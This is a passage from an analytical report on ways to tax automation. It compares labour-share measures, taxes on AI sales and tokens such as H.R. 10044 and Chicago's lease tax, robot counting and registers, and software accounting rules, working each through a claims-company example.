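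The remaining two proposals avoid measuring automation. One would abolish the employer's half of payroll tax, but payroll and self-employment contributions supply about a third of net federal revenue, so the government would have to replace the lost revenue. The other would raise the corporate tax rate, including for firms that automated nothing. A higher rate would also make deductions for machines more valuable, which would give firms another reason to buy them.

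The ratio that economists use most is the labour share:

labour share = payroll ÷ value added

This table applies the formula to the claims company, along with the two ratios above.

| | Before the cuts | Routes 1, 3 and 4 (AI service, contractor with AI, contractor abroad) | Route 2 (own system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $6.0 million | $3.6 million | $4.2 million |
| Value added | $10.0 million | $9.4 million | $10.0 million |
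| Labour share | 60% | 38.3% | 42% |
| Profit ÷ payroll | 0.59 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Revenue per employee | $100,000 | $166,667 | $156,250 |

Every ratio changes sharply when the company cuts the jobs, but the ratios are the same whether it uses the AI service or the foreign contractor. The change is smallest on route 2, where the company runs the AI itself, because the engineers' salaries count as payroll.

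The ratio works better for replacing lost revenue. Suppose the government expects claims companies to have a labour share of 60% and charges 15.3% on any payroll shortfall. On route 2 the shortfall is $1.8 million and the tax is $275,400, which equals the payroll taxes the government lost. On the other routes the tax is $312,120 and the loss is $367,200. Meisel would count only revenue and employees within the country, so sending work abroad would raise a company's tax just as automation does.

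A government that wanted to tax only automation could also look at the contractor's accounts. A domestic contractor that uses a program to decide claims has a lower labour share than one that employs people to do so. But a foreign contractor does not file accounts with the same tax office.

### Sector baselines, mergers and new firms

A firm's labour share means little without a comparison. An oil refinery pays out much less of its value added in wages than a law firm does, whether or not it has automated anything recently, so Abbott and Bogenschneider refer to industry standards. But if every claims company bought the AI service, the industry's labour share would also fall to 38.3%, and no company would be below the standard.

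The government could instead fix the standard at its level in some earlier year, but the labour share also changes for reasons unrelated to automation. If the claims company raised its prices by 20% and changed nothing else, its labour share would fall from 60% to 50% and it would owe tax. Conversely, if competition forced the company to pass its whole saving from the AI service on to customers, its labour share would be 48.5% instead of 38.3%, although it had automated just as much. Averaging over several years would smooth out temporary price changes but not lasting ones.

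Mergers cause a similar problem. If the claims company, before cutting any jobs, bought a software firm with the same value added and a payroll of $2 million, the combined labour share would be 40%, even though nobody had lost work to a machine. The tax office can correct for this by adding up the two firms' past accounts, which also give 40%, and using that as the starting point. Correcting for the sale of a division is harder, because the division may never have filed its own accounts.

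A new firm has no earlier accounts to compare with its current ones. A start-up might handle the same $10 million of claims with five employees and pay $1.425 million for AI at the same price per job. It has never laid anyone off, so it would owe no layoff tax. Its labour share would be 3.5%, and one could tell how much work it has automated only by comparing it with older claims companies. Under the 60% standard it would owe about $741,000 a year.

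That calculation treats the start-up as a claims company. If the tax office classed it as a software firm, the standard would be lower and so would the tax. A company that licenses out its patents could have an equally low labour share without automating anything. The government might exempt firms in their first few years to avoid penalising new businesses, but then the owners of the claims company could close it and move its customers to a start-up.

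## The view that AI should be taxed where it is sold

Supporters of a third approach would tax AI providers on what they bill their customers. The accounts of a five-person start-up do not show how much work it has automated, but its AI provider knows exactly what the start-up bought, having billed it for $1.425 million. The provider would pay tax on that bill, and the tax office would not need to know what the start-up did with the AI or how many people it used to employ.

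The approach depends on AI having few sellers, each of which tracks usage. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, points out that AI companies already do this to charge their largest customers. A tax on sales also treats old and new firms alike. A 3% tax on the start-up's bill would be $42,750, and nobody would have to decide whether the start-up was a claims company or a software firm.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

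H.R. 10044, the bill that Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026, is the most detailed American version of this tax. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the tax would fall on certain firms that develop, sell access to or modify large foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, and the tax would start a year after the bill became law. Each year a firm would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

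token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens processed

revenue amount = 3% × (revenue from AI services + covered transactions with related companies)

The bill counts transactions with related companies so that a provider cannot shrink its revenue by selling cheaply to a sister company. The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and both rise by formula above that level. The bill uses the U-4 measure, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual unemployment count. The rates therefore depend on the national job market, not on what happens at the buyer's firm.

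In May, Casar wanted to measure both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, and to charge a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. The bill replaced computing power with revenue. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token.

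A fixed charge per token would create a serious risk of avoidance, because a provider whose model splits a page into 1,000 tokens could redesign it to use 500 and halve its tax. But H.R. 10044 taxes the market value of tokens, and a provider that halved the number would probably double the price of each, leaving its tax about the same. The revenue amount is more useful against a provider that stops pricing by the token and charges by the month or by the task.

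Three percent of revenue would also be the larger amount for most ordinary sales. If a provider sells all its tokens at the market price, their value equals its revenue, so 3% of revenue is more than 2% of token value. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. That could happen if a provider gave away a popular chatbot or sold flat-rate subscriptions to very heavy users, and the tax office would then have to value tokens that nobody had bought individually. For most sellers, the "token tax" would in effect be a 3% tax on AI revenue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a tax at the same rate on revenue from model usage, according to Osmonbekov.

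On route 1, the claims company pays an AI provider $600,000 a year. The token amount is $12,000 and the revenue amount is $18,000, so the provider owes $18,000. That is about a tenth of the $183,600 in employer payroll tax that the government lost. Rep. Greg Casar says the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel out the tax break for automating, but at the starting rates it would cancel very little of that break. Even if the provider passed on the whole tax, the service would cost $618,000 a year, compared with $2.58 million for the 40 handlers.

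The provider would also owe $18,000 if the claims company kept all 100 handlers and bought each of them a $6,000 AI assistant. That would be augmentation, but the provider's invoice would be the same. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would tax certain uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts", but a buyer's own job cuts do not change the tax rate. This matters little if the aim is to raise money, but a government that wanted to discourage replacement would also make helpful tools more expensive.

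A tax on AI sales separates two routes that look the same in the company's accounts. If the contractor on route 3 spends $200,000 of its fee on AI from a provider that the bill covers, the provider owes $6,000, even if the claims company doesn't know that a program decides its claims. The contractor on route 4 employs people and buys no AI, so no one owes the tax. The tax is weakest when a foreign contractor buys from a foreign provider, because the US tax office may see neither of them.

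### A charge per token or a share of the price

Other proposals are simpler. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would instead add a percentage to the price. His *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* gives the example of a 10% surcharge on token charges, with the money held in a protected fund for displaced workers until Congress decides how to spend it.

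A fixed charge per token and a percentage of the price can produce very different taxes because token prices vary so much. If the claims company's provider charges $10 per million tokens, $600,000 buys 60 billion tokens, and a tax of 50 cents per million comes to $30,000. If the provider charges $1, the same money buys 600 billion tokens and the tax is $300,000. A fixed charge therefore falls hardest on cheap models. A percentage tax like Weinberg's surcharge shrinks as AI gets cheaper. If the price fell by 90% and the company used as much AI as before, the surcharge would fall from $60,000 to $6,000, although the same 40 jobs would still be gone.

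Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. But the AI service costs only a quarter of the wages it replaced, so the surcharge raises $60,000, about a third of the lost payroll tax. A percentage tax on a firm's AI bill recovers a smaller share of the lost payroll tax when the firm saves more by automating.

Some proposals are too vague to calculate the tax. The AI Daily Brief reports that Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a fee on companies' AI use of a fraction of a cent per token. That could mean Cuban's maximum of 0.00005 cents per token, which is $0.50 per million tokens. It could also mean a tenth of a cent, which is $1,000 per million tokens, or a hundred times the price of a service that charges $10 per million.

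A token is also not a standard unit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the number depends on the language. A flat charge per token would therefore tax the same request differently. Irwin and colleagues propose a separate percentage for each family of models, adjusted for language. They also want governments to have standard fallback rates based on average use, because outsiders cannot yet reliably check a provider's token counts.

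### Whether businesses should pay

Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax in the country where the customer is billed, so that countries without AI companies could also raise money from the tax. They would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. They would also exempt AI that businesses buy because, as Korinek and Lockwood argue, taxing what firms use in production distorts production.

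The exemption would remove most workplace automation, including the claims company's AI service, from the tax. A person who replaced their accountant with a paid chatbot to do a tax return would pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues worry that AI will replace workers and so reduce the revenue from taxes on labour, but their tax would raise nothing from the firms that replace workers with AI. It could still make up some of the lost revenue, as any tax on consumption could.

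Tom Steyer's campaign wanted the reverse. Its spokesperson said his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use" and not to consumers, Bloomberg Government reported. Under either plan, a provider must know which customers are businesses. This is much easier to determine than whether a customer has automated a job, but it is not always obvious, since a freelancer may use a personal subscription for work. Sales taxes already deal with this problem by requiring exempt customers to give the seller a certificate.

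Collecting the tax where the customer lives could also cause a trade dispute. Several European countries tax the digital services of large technology companies, most of them American, and the United States threatened those countries with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce a token tax together, because a group would be harder to pressure.

### Deciding which companies sell AI

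A tax on AI sales needs a definition of an AI seller, and many of the largest sellers also sell other things. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* has the most elaborate definition. The bill would require a one-time transfer of stock rather than tax sales, but a company's sales would determine whether it is covered. Each large AI company covered would give a public fund half of its stock in newly issued shares, so a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million.

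The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Four kinds of business count:

- AI data centres, including any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware
- chips, computers and networking equipment for those data centres or for running AI at scale
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve
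- researching or making robots that use AI to work partly or fully without direct human control

The list covers chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as companies that train models. It may also cover a software company that builds someone else's large model into its own product, because that could count as distributing the model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the size of this group first among the bill's practical problems. The claims company doesn't fall into the group by any of the four routes, because it earns its money from claims.

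The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, would require a company that sells both AI and other products to separate its AI business within 90 days. The AI business could not then own, lend to or share directors with a company in another line of work. The tax office would not have to decide how much of a mixed company's stock comes from AI, but some of the largest companies in the world would have to restructure that quickly. H.R. 10044 would not break up companies, so the tax office would have to work out how much of their revenue comes from AI.

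A minor provision of the Sanders bill would require businesses that spend more than a threshold amount in a year on AI services, computing equipment, data centres or advanced robots to report the total and name the sellers. The threshold is the one US tax law uses to define a small business. It is currently about $32 million, so the claims company's $600,000 would go unreported. With a much lower threshold, the tax office could check each firm's AI purchases against the sellers' figures, but it still would not know what the firms did with the AI.

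### Chicago's tax on cloud software

Chicago already taxes AI at the point of sale, under a tax on leases that dates from 1974. In 1994 the city added a definition that covers customers who pay to use a provider's computer remotely to enter, change or retrieve data, which fits most modern cloud software. The Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015) sets out how the tax works. It depends on the customer's location rather than the computer's, and applies whether the contract calls the deal a lease or a licence. Free use is untaxed. The seller collects the tax if it has enough of a connection to the city, and otherwise the customer owes it directly.

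Chicago taxes paid ChatGPT subscriptions but not the free version, according to *Chicago starts taxing ChatGPT, artificial intelligence* by Illinois Policy, a think tank that opposes the tax. The rate rose from 11% to 15% in January 2026 and cannot rise again before 2028, according to EY's *Chicago FY26 budget bill increases various taxes* (2026). The tax raised a little over $800 million a year before the increase, according to ArcaMax, and the city expected the increase to bring in $415.2 million, according to WTTW News. Some of this money comes from rented equipment.

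In Chicago, the claims company would pay $90,000 a year on route 1, five times what H.R. 10044 would raise at first and about half of the lost payroll tax. The mayor presented the increase as a tax on big technology companies. In the article ArcaMax carried, Justin Marlowe, director of the Center for Municipal Finance at the University of Chicago, said small businesses using cloud computing would end up paying it.

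Chicago collects a substantial tax on remote software using invoices and billing addresses, without inspecting workplaces. The city taxes spreadsheets and AI models at the same rate, so it has never had to separate AI from other software, but it does have to separate software from services, which are exempt. If a customer pays a provider to write a report, the city treats the charge as payment for a service. The contractors on routes 3 and 4 also sell a service, so the claims company would pay no lease tax on either contract. An AI provider that charged per decided claim instead of per token could argue that it too was selling a service.

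Illinois's revenue department concluded in September 2025 that generative AI delivered through a website or app is a non-taxable service, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Illinois DOR Clarifies Non-Taxable Status of Cloud-Based AI Services* (2025). A Chicago business can buy an AI subscription that the state regards as a service but the city regards as a lease.

AI sold as part of a bundle is also hard to tax. When a provider charges one price for taxable software and untaxed services, Chicago taxes the whole price unless the taxpayer can prove that at least half of it is for the untaxed part. The same rule in an AI tax would exempt an office package if the AI assistant made up only a third of the price, which would encourage sellers to put AI into larger packages. A government could instead ask sellers to divide the price, but they would then choose how to divide it.

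Hard cases take time to decide even under a settled law. A news website asked Chicago in February 2025 whether its subscriptions were exempt, and the Chicago Department of Finance's *Private Letter Ruling* (2025) confirmed six months later that they were. Exemption can also depend on the type of buyer. EY notes that insurance companies may be exempt, so the claims company might not owe the $90,000 if it were itself an insurer.

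### Open-weight models and the return of the firm-level test

On route 2 the claims company runs an open-weight model itself, so there is no invoice to tax. Cuban would exempt such models, partly to avoid holding back innovation. Irwin and colleagues call companies that run their own models a core problem for their plan and have no working solution.

H.R. 10044 has a rule for this case. Casar's office says the company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs". The claims company did, since its payroll fell even with the engineers included. It has no AI revenue, so it would presumably owe the token amount. If its tokens would have cost $600,000 from a commercial provider, the tax would be $12,000. Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use, and if the market value were $60,000, the tax would be $1,200. Either figure depends on the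 company counting its own tokens.

Most cases would be less clear. If a company installed an open-weight model in a year when it also lost customers, the tax office would have to decide whether the model or the lost customers had reduced its payroll. A growing company that ran a model instead of hiring would not have reduced its payroll at all, and neither would the five-person start-up. A contractor that ran an open-weight model might owe nothing, because it would cut its client's workforce costs and not its own.

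"Workforce costs" is also broader than automation. A firm that gave its staff an AI tool and then cut their hours would reduce those costs, even though people still did every task. To apply the rule, the tax office would need to know what the firm would have spent on workers without the model, which a tax on sales was supposed to make unnecessary.

A company running its own model would also be the only one with evidence of how the model is used. It could say that the model only assists its staff, and there would be no provider's records to compare with its own, as there are when a provider sells AI. New York's experience with layoff notices, where no employer cited AI in the first year, suggests that few companies would volunteer the information.

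Congress could drop the test and tax every business that runs an open-weight model. It would no longer have to establish why payroll fell, but it would still have to find the models and count their tokens. It could also ignore open-weight models, as Cuban suggests. At a rate of 3%, few firms would switch to one just to avoid the tax. But the rate in H.R. 10044 rises with unemployment, so the incentive to switch would grow just when the government most needed the money. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring hardware to find companies that run their own models, and say this would also require a way to verify which companies use AI labour.

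## Whether robots can be counted firm by firm

If a government can measure any kind of automation at each firm, it should be able to measure industrial robots. They are large and expensive, they come from specialist suppliers, and engineers and customs officers already have definitions of them. They are also hard to hide, whereas a company can run an AI model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing.

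### How the robot industry counts

The standard figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 summary of the latest World Robotics report, reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during 2025, 59% of them in China.

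The federation mostly follows ISO 8373, an international standard that defines robot terms. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, explains how its statisticians apply the standard. An industrial robot is a machine that handles objects or tools under automatic control and moves along at least three axes. Users must be able to change its movements without altering its parts, and to adapt it to a different job by altering them.

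The International Federation of Robotics' definition of an industrial robot excludes conveyors, lifts and knitting machines, which do only one job, and most of the self-driving carts that move goods around warehouses. If a cart carries a robot arm, the federation counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot. An arm that loads a machine tool does not count if the machine tool controls it, but it generally does if it has its own controller. Two factories could therefore use similar arms for the same work and have different robot counts. The difference matters little in a world total, but a tax on each robot would give buyers a reason to choose the arm without its own controller.

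The federation gets its data from robot suppliers, or from national robotics associations when suppliers do not report directly. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) reports that the results cover more than 90% of the world market. Suppliers fill in two questionnaires on installations by country, one broken down by application and the other by customer industry. Neither breakdown identifies the buyer, so the federation could not give a government a list of robots by owner.

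A robot's supplier may not know the final owner. Many robots go first to a system integrator, a company that builds them into a production line for someone else. If the integrator exports a robot without telling the supplier, the robot appears in the wrong country's figures. The figures also omit robots that a manufacturer builds for its own use.

Confidentiality rules remove more detail, because the federation publishes a figure only if at least four companies contributed to it. Otherwise, it moves the figure into an "unspecified" category and shows a zero in its place. Between 1993 and 2019, an average of 45.2% of a country's robot stock was not assigned to an industry, partly because of this rule and partly because suppliers do not always know the customer's industry. The share was 27.9% in western and northern Europe, and it has fallen sharply everywhere since 2005. These gaps make research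 harder, but they are reasonable in a database that the industry built to inform its own members.

### What a 12-year service life does to the count

Suppliers know how many robots they sold, but not how many still work. Japan's robotics association reports its own figure for robots in use. For every other country, the federation assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years and adds up the installations over that period. According to Müller, a pilot study in 2000 suggested a life closer to 15 years. Tax write-off periods are much shorter, at five years in the United States and five or six in Germany. Some of the cheap robots now on sale may last less than five years.

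Estimates of the robot stock depend heavily on how long robots are assumed to last. The International Federation of Robotics put the world stock at 4.66 million at the end of 2024. Adding up the annual installations in its *World Robotics 2025* (2025) gives about 4.2 million if robots last ten years and about 2.5 million if they last five.

Jurkat and colleagues also tried a method that economists commonly use for other equipment, in which a fixed share of the stock wears out each year:

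stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + robots installed this year

δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Of the rates tried (5%, 10% and 15%), 5% came closest to the federation's figures. The 12-year rule implies a δ that varies from year to year. In 2024 the stock grew by 8.9% and factories installed 542,076 robots, so the rule must have retired about 161,000, or less than 4% of the previous year's stock. That rate is low because the rule retires the robots bought 12 years earlier, when the market was much smaller. It is a poor measure of how many robots factories actually scrapped.

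The rule can be completely wrong for a single company. Under it, a factory that installed 100 robots in 2013 and none since would have 100 at the end of 2024 and none a year later, even if all of them were still welding. A government dealing directly with the factory would not need the rule, because it could ask how many robots were working and send someone to check.

### Density and its denominator

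Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 employees, usually in manufacturing. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) gives the same ratio per 1,000 employees, using employment figures from a mix of international and national sources. Those figures can introduce more error than the robot counts.

In September 2025, the *Foreword* to that year's World Robotics report (Scheuter, 2025) gave China a density of 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the third highest in the world. In April 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* gave China 166 for the same year, the 22nd highest. The world average fell from 177 to 132. The figures changed because of new Chinese employment data. With about 2.03 million robots, a density of 567 implies 36 million manufacturing workers,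 while 166 implies 122 million.

In 2024 the president of the International Federation of Robotics quoted a Chinese manufacturing workforce of around 37 million, in *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024). China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by the Substack writer ameliakmichael, had already found the likely cause of the gap. The federation's old figure matched a Chinese series that leaves out private companies and rural ones.

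A company knows how many people it employs, but its robot density can change even when its number of robots does not. A factory with 10 robots and 200 employees has a density of 500 robots per 10,000 employees. If it contracts out its cleaning, canteen and warehouse work and cuts its own staff to 100, its density doubles to 1,000.

### Spreading national figures over regions

Researchers who study how robots affect local jobs have to estimate where the robots are. They take the number of robots each industry added per 1,000 workers nationally, multiply it by the industry's share of jobs in an area, and add up the results. Suppose car makers added 20 robots per 1,000 workers and food producers added one. A town with 30% of its workers in car plants and 10% in food plants then has an exposure of 6.1 robots per 1,000 workers (0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 1).

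Acemoglu and Restrepo used this approach to study the United States from 1990 to 2007. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) reports that they found one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Raj and Seamans report that a similar study in Germany found that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss.

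Koch and colleagues object that the method treats all firms in an industry as equally able and willing to use robots. The town in the example would have an exposure of 6.1 even if its own car plant had no robots. That may be tolerable in an average over hundreds of areas, but a tax office could not use the figure to tax the car plant.

### Four sources that look inside the industry

Some researchers have identified robots at individual firms. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2022) used French customs records, and Koch and colleagues used an annual survey of Spanish manufacturers. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) used robot questions in a large survey of German workplaces. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey.

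| Source | Coverage | How it finds robots | What it records about quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | 64,173 French manufacturers, 1994–2013 | Customs code for industrial robots | Value of all robots imported so far |
| Koch and colleagues | About 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year, 1990–2016 | The firm's answer | Only whether it uses robots |
| Deng and colleagues | 15,307 German plants in all sectors, 2014–2018 | The plant's answer | Number of robots each year |
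| Acemoglu and colleagues | Over 300,000 US firms in all sectors, 2016–2018 | The firm's answer | Low, moderate or high use |

Robots are rare. Only 765 of the French firms, or 1.2%, ever imported one. In Germany, 1.55% of all plants and 8.22% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018. Even in plastics and motor vehicles, the two German industries where robots were most common, about three-quarters of plants had none. In the US, 2% of firms used robots, but these were large firms that employed 15.7% of all workers and 45% of manufacturing workers.

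Robots are also concentrated in a small share of plants. Deng and colleagues estimate that 5% of the German plants with robots held 52% of the stock. Their survey draws on about 2 million employers, so roughly 31,000 plants had robots and about 1,600 of those held half of them, few enough for a tax authority to inspect.

The customs records are the closest of the four to what a tax office would use, because firms did not fill them in for researchers. They have several gaps:

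- A firm that buys a robot from a French maker or distributor does not import it, so it appears to have none. The distributor may appear as a robot user instead, and so may a leasing company that imports robots and rents them out.
- Firms did not have to list what they bought from other EU countries if their total EU imports were below a threshold, which rose from €40,000 before 2002 to €460,000 from 2011. A small firm could buy a German robot without any record of it.
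- Peugeot and Renault are missing because the statistics office had accounts only for each group as a whole.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues reduced the first two problems by studying only manufacturers with more than ten employees and dropping firms that install machinery. Outside the car industry, the number of importers in each industry correlates at 0.79 with the federation's robot stock. This is a good match at the industry level, but it can't show that the records identify the right firms within each industry.

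The surveys avoid most of these gaps because they ask what a firm uses, which should include leased robots and those bought at home. They measure quantity less well. A Spanish firm with one robot gives the same answer as a firm with 500, and American firms may differ in what they call "moderate" or "high" use. The German survey asks for a number, but in 2019 it asked plants for figures going back to 2014. None of the four records how many hours the robots run, so a robot used for three shifts a day counts the same as one used for a single shift.

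The results also depend on whether a survey covers plants or enterprises. Deng and colleagues found that 1.55% of plants used robots, while a Eurostat survey found that 3% of German enterprises used industrial robots. They call the two figures very similar, and for research the gap may not matter. But the second is almost twice the first, which would matter to a government estimating how many taxpayers it would have.

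A robot count leaves out dedicated equipment, such as automatic storage systems, which the federation's definition excludes. In the US survey, almost 20% of firms used such equipment, ten times as many as used robots, and these firms employed 36.4% of workers. Firms linked robots and AI to automation more often than other technologies. But dedicated equipment and specialised software are much more common, so most workers at automating firms were at firms that automated with one of these.

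### Why firms with robots often grow

Spanish firms that began using robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50% more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never used them had over 20% fewer. But firms choose whether to buy robots, and the Spanish firms that did were already larger and more productive, so this comparison doesn't show that robots create jobs.

Koch and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each firm's change over time and giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. Adopters still did better, with output rising by 20–25% and employment by about 10% within four years. Labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of the new jobs came at the expense of other firms. When robot-using firms' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs.

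This comparison can correct only for differences that the survey recorded. A manufacturer that wins a big contract hires people to increase output, and the higher output justifies the fixed cost of robots. Jobs and robots then rise together because the contract caused both. Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that such increases in demand explain much of the growth among adopters.

Robots can also raise employment without any such contract. In the French study's model, a firm has automated a share κ of its tasks. If it automates slightly more while demand for its product stays the same, employment changes by:

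% change in jobs = [(σ − 1) × ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − κ)] × percentage-point change in κ

Here σ measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and w/r is the cost of a person relative to a machine. The first term is the extra work from selling more at a lower price, and the second is displacement. Suppose σ is 3 and a person costs twice as much as a machine, which makes the first term 1.39. Automating one more percentage point of tasks then adds about 0.14% more jobs at a firm that has already automated 20% of its tasks, but cuts about 0.61% at a firm that has automated half of them.

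Bonfiglioli and colleagues first looked at timing to separate displacement from rising demand. Firms tended to import robots after a period of growth, and their employment then declined.

They then compared robots with the firm's other equipment. Suppose a firm has €1 million of robots among €10 million of capital. If demand rises by half and the firm expands in proportion, it will have €1.5 million of robots among €15 million, and the robots' share will still be 10%. If it buys €500,000 of robots and nothing else, the share rises to 14.3%. A rise in the share is therefore a sign of automation, whereas a rise in the number of robots may only be a sign of growth. After firms first imported robots, they had about 11% more employees than one would otherwise expect, but a 10% rise in the robots' share of capital went with about 1.4% fewer employees.

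The share could still reflect other things that affect employment, such as wages. The third test therefore didn't use firms' purchases. It measured exposure by combining how well each industry suits robots with how many of a firm's workers in 1994 had jobs that robots could do. More exposed firms went on to import more robots and cut more jobs. This is the study's best evidence that robots displaced workers at the firms that installed them, but it assumes that the exposed jobs weren't disappearing for another reason, such as competition from cheap imports.

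The choice of measure can reverse automation's estimated effect on employment. Another group of economists used the same French data but measured automation by spending on industrial equipment and by electricity use, and found that it raised employment. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader measure, because much industrial equipment helps workers instead of replacing them. A tax on robots would therefore more often fall on machines that replace workers than a tax on all equipment would, but it would still miss the job losses at firms without robots.

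### A register of robots

A government could get better data than any of these sources provide by requiring firms to register the robots on their premises, as they register vehicles. Registration would cover leased robots and robots that a firm built itself, and nobody would have to assume a service life. Unlike South Korea's tax credit, it would give firms a reason to leave robots out, but the tax office could check the entries against suppliers' sales and customs records, and visit the largest users.

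The register would not settle what counts as one robot, the problem Holtz-Eakin raised, because the federation counts each arm as one robot, whatever its size. Taxing robots by price would solve that problem, but Jurkat and colleagues report that the robot is only about a third of the cost of an installed system, with the rest going on software, computers and other equipment. On a €300,000 system, a 5% tax on the robot would raise €5,000, and the seller could lower the tax by charging less for the arm and more for the software.

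The claims company has no robots on any of its four routes, so its register would be empty and its robot density would be zero before and after it cuts the 40 jobs. The five-person start-up's density would also be zero. In the US survey, the claims company could truthfully report heavy use of AI and no use of robotics on route 1 or route 2.

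## Whether software and AI show up in a firm's books

A robot register would miss the claims company because the company automates with software. But the company still has to account for its spending, and accountants have detailed rules for recording software. If those rules separated automation spending from other costs, a government could take the figure straight from the company's books.

A firm either expenses a cost, deducting the full amount from the current year's profit, or capitalizes it, recording it as an asset and writing it off over the years it expects to use the asset. Only capitalized software appears on the balance sheet.

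### When software becomes an asset

*How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, explains the US rules for software that a firm uses in its own business (ASC 350-40). The rules divide a project into three stages. The firm expenses the cost of comparing options and testing whether an approach is viable, capitalizes the cost of writing, configuring and testing the software, and expenses training and maintenance after the launch. It can start capitalizing costs only when the preliminary work is over, managers have committed the money and completion is probable.

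During development, a firm can capitalize payments to outsiders for services that go directly into the project, and its employees' pay for the hours they work on it. Even then, it must expense general overheads, according to Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*.

On route 2, the claims company pays four engineers a total of $600,000 a year to build a system on an open-weight model. If they spend the whole year writing and testing it, all $600,000 can become an asset. If their time sheets show that 30% of their hours went on early experiments and maintenance, the asset is $420,000. Crowe notes that a free licence leaves nothing to capitalize, so the asset consists of the engineers' pay for adapting the model and includes nothing for the model itself, even though it decides the claims.

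Capitalizing the full $600,000 raises the company's first-year profit from $5.48 million to $6.08 million. Writing the cost off over the following three years lowers profit by $200,000 in each. If the engineers add new functions every year and the company capitalizes all their pay, the asset grows to $1.2 million by the end of the third year and stays there. A company that expensed the same work would have no software asset.

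Capitalization also affects the labour share. Payroll on route 2 is $4.2 million, but if the company records the engineers' pay as an asset, the income statement shows only $3.6 million. A tax office that used the lower figure would calculate a labour share of 36% instead of 42%. It would then wrongly conclude that route 2 leaves less of the company's income to workers than the AI service does. To avoid this error, it would need to take payroll from payroll tax returns.

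### Why a rented AI model leaves no asset

A firm that uses software on a provider's computers has bought a software licence only if it has the right to take possession of the software during the contract without a significant penalty, and could feasibly run it on its own or another company's machines. Most business AI subscriptions don't meet these conditions, because the provider keeps the model. The customer has bought a service, so the fee is an expense.

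On route 1, the company therefore records the $600,000 as an expense, not an asset. It could capitalize some of the cost of connecting the provider's model to its claims system, but only as a prepaid expense spread over the length of the contract. EisnerAmper's *AI Development Cost Under US GAAP* describes this treatment, in which only the set-up costs qualify, as the most common one for hosted AI. The fees on routes 3 and 4 are also expenses, so the AI service, the contractor with AI and the contractor abroad can all appear in the accounts as a $600,000 bill for outside services.

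Whether software appears as an asset on a firm's books depends on who holds it, even when it does the same 40 jobs. If the claims company built its own system and later switched to a rented one, it would write off its software asset but be just as automated as before.

### How much judgement the 2025 revision leaves

In September 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, removed the three stages. Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on the Accounting for and Disclosure of Software Costs* (2025) explains that a firm will start capitalizing once managers have committed the money and the firm will probably finish the software and use it as intended. A project fails this test while it has novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet shown to work, or while the firm has not settled the main things the software must do. The change, known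 as ASU 2025-06, applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, but firms can adopt it earlier, so similar firms may be following different rules until then.

Many AI projects have unproven features, so firms will probably expense more of their cost under the new rule. Deloitte gives the example of a company that had capitalized $2 million on a project with novel features. The project no longer qualifies for capitalization when the company adopts the rule. Under one permitted transition method, the company removes the $2 million from its balance sheet, although it is still building the same software.

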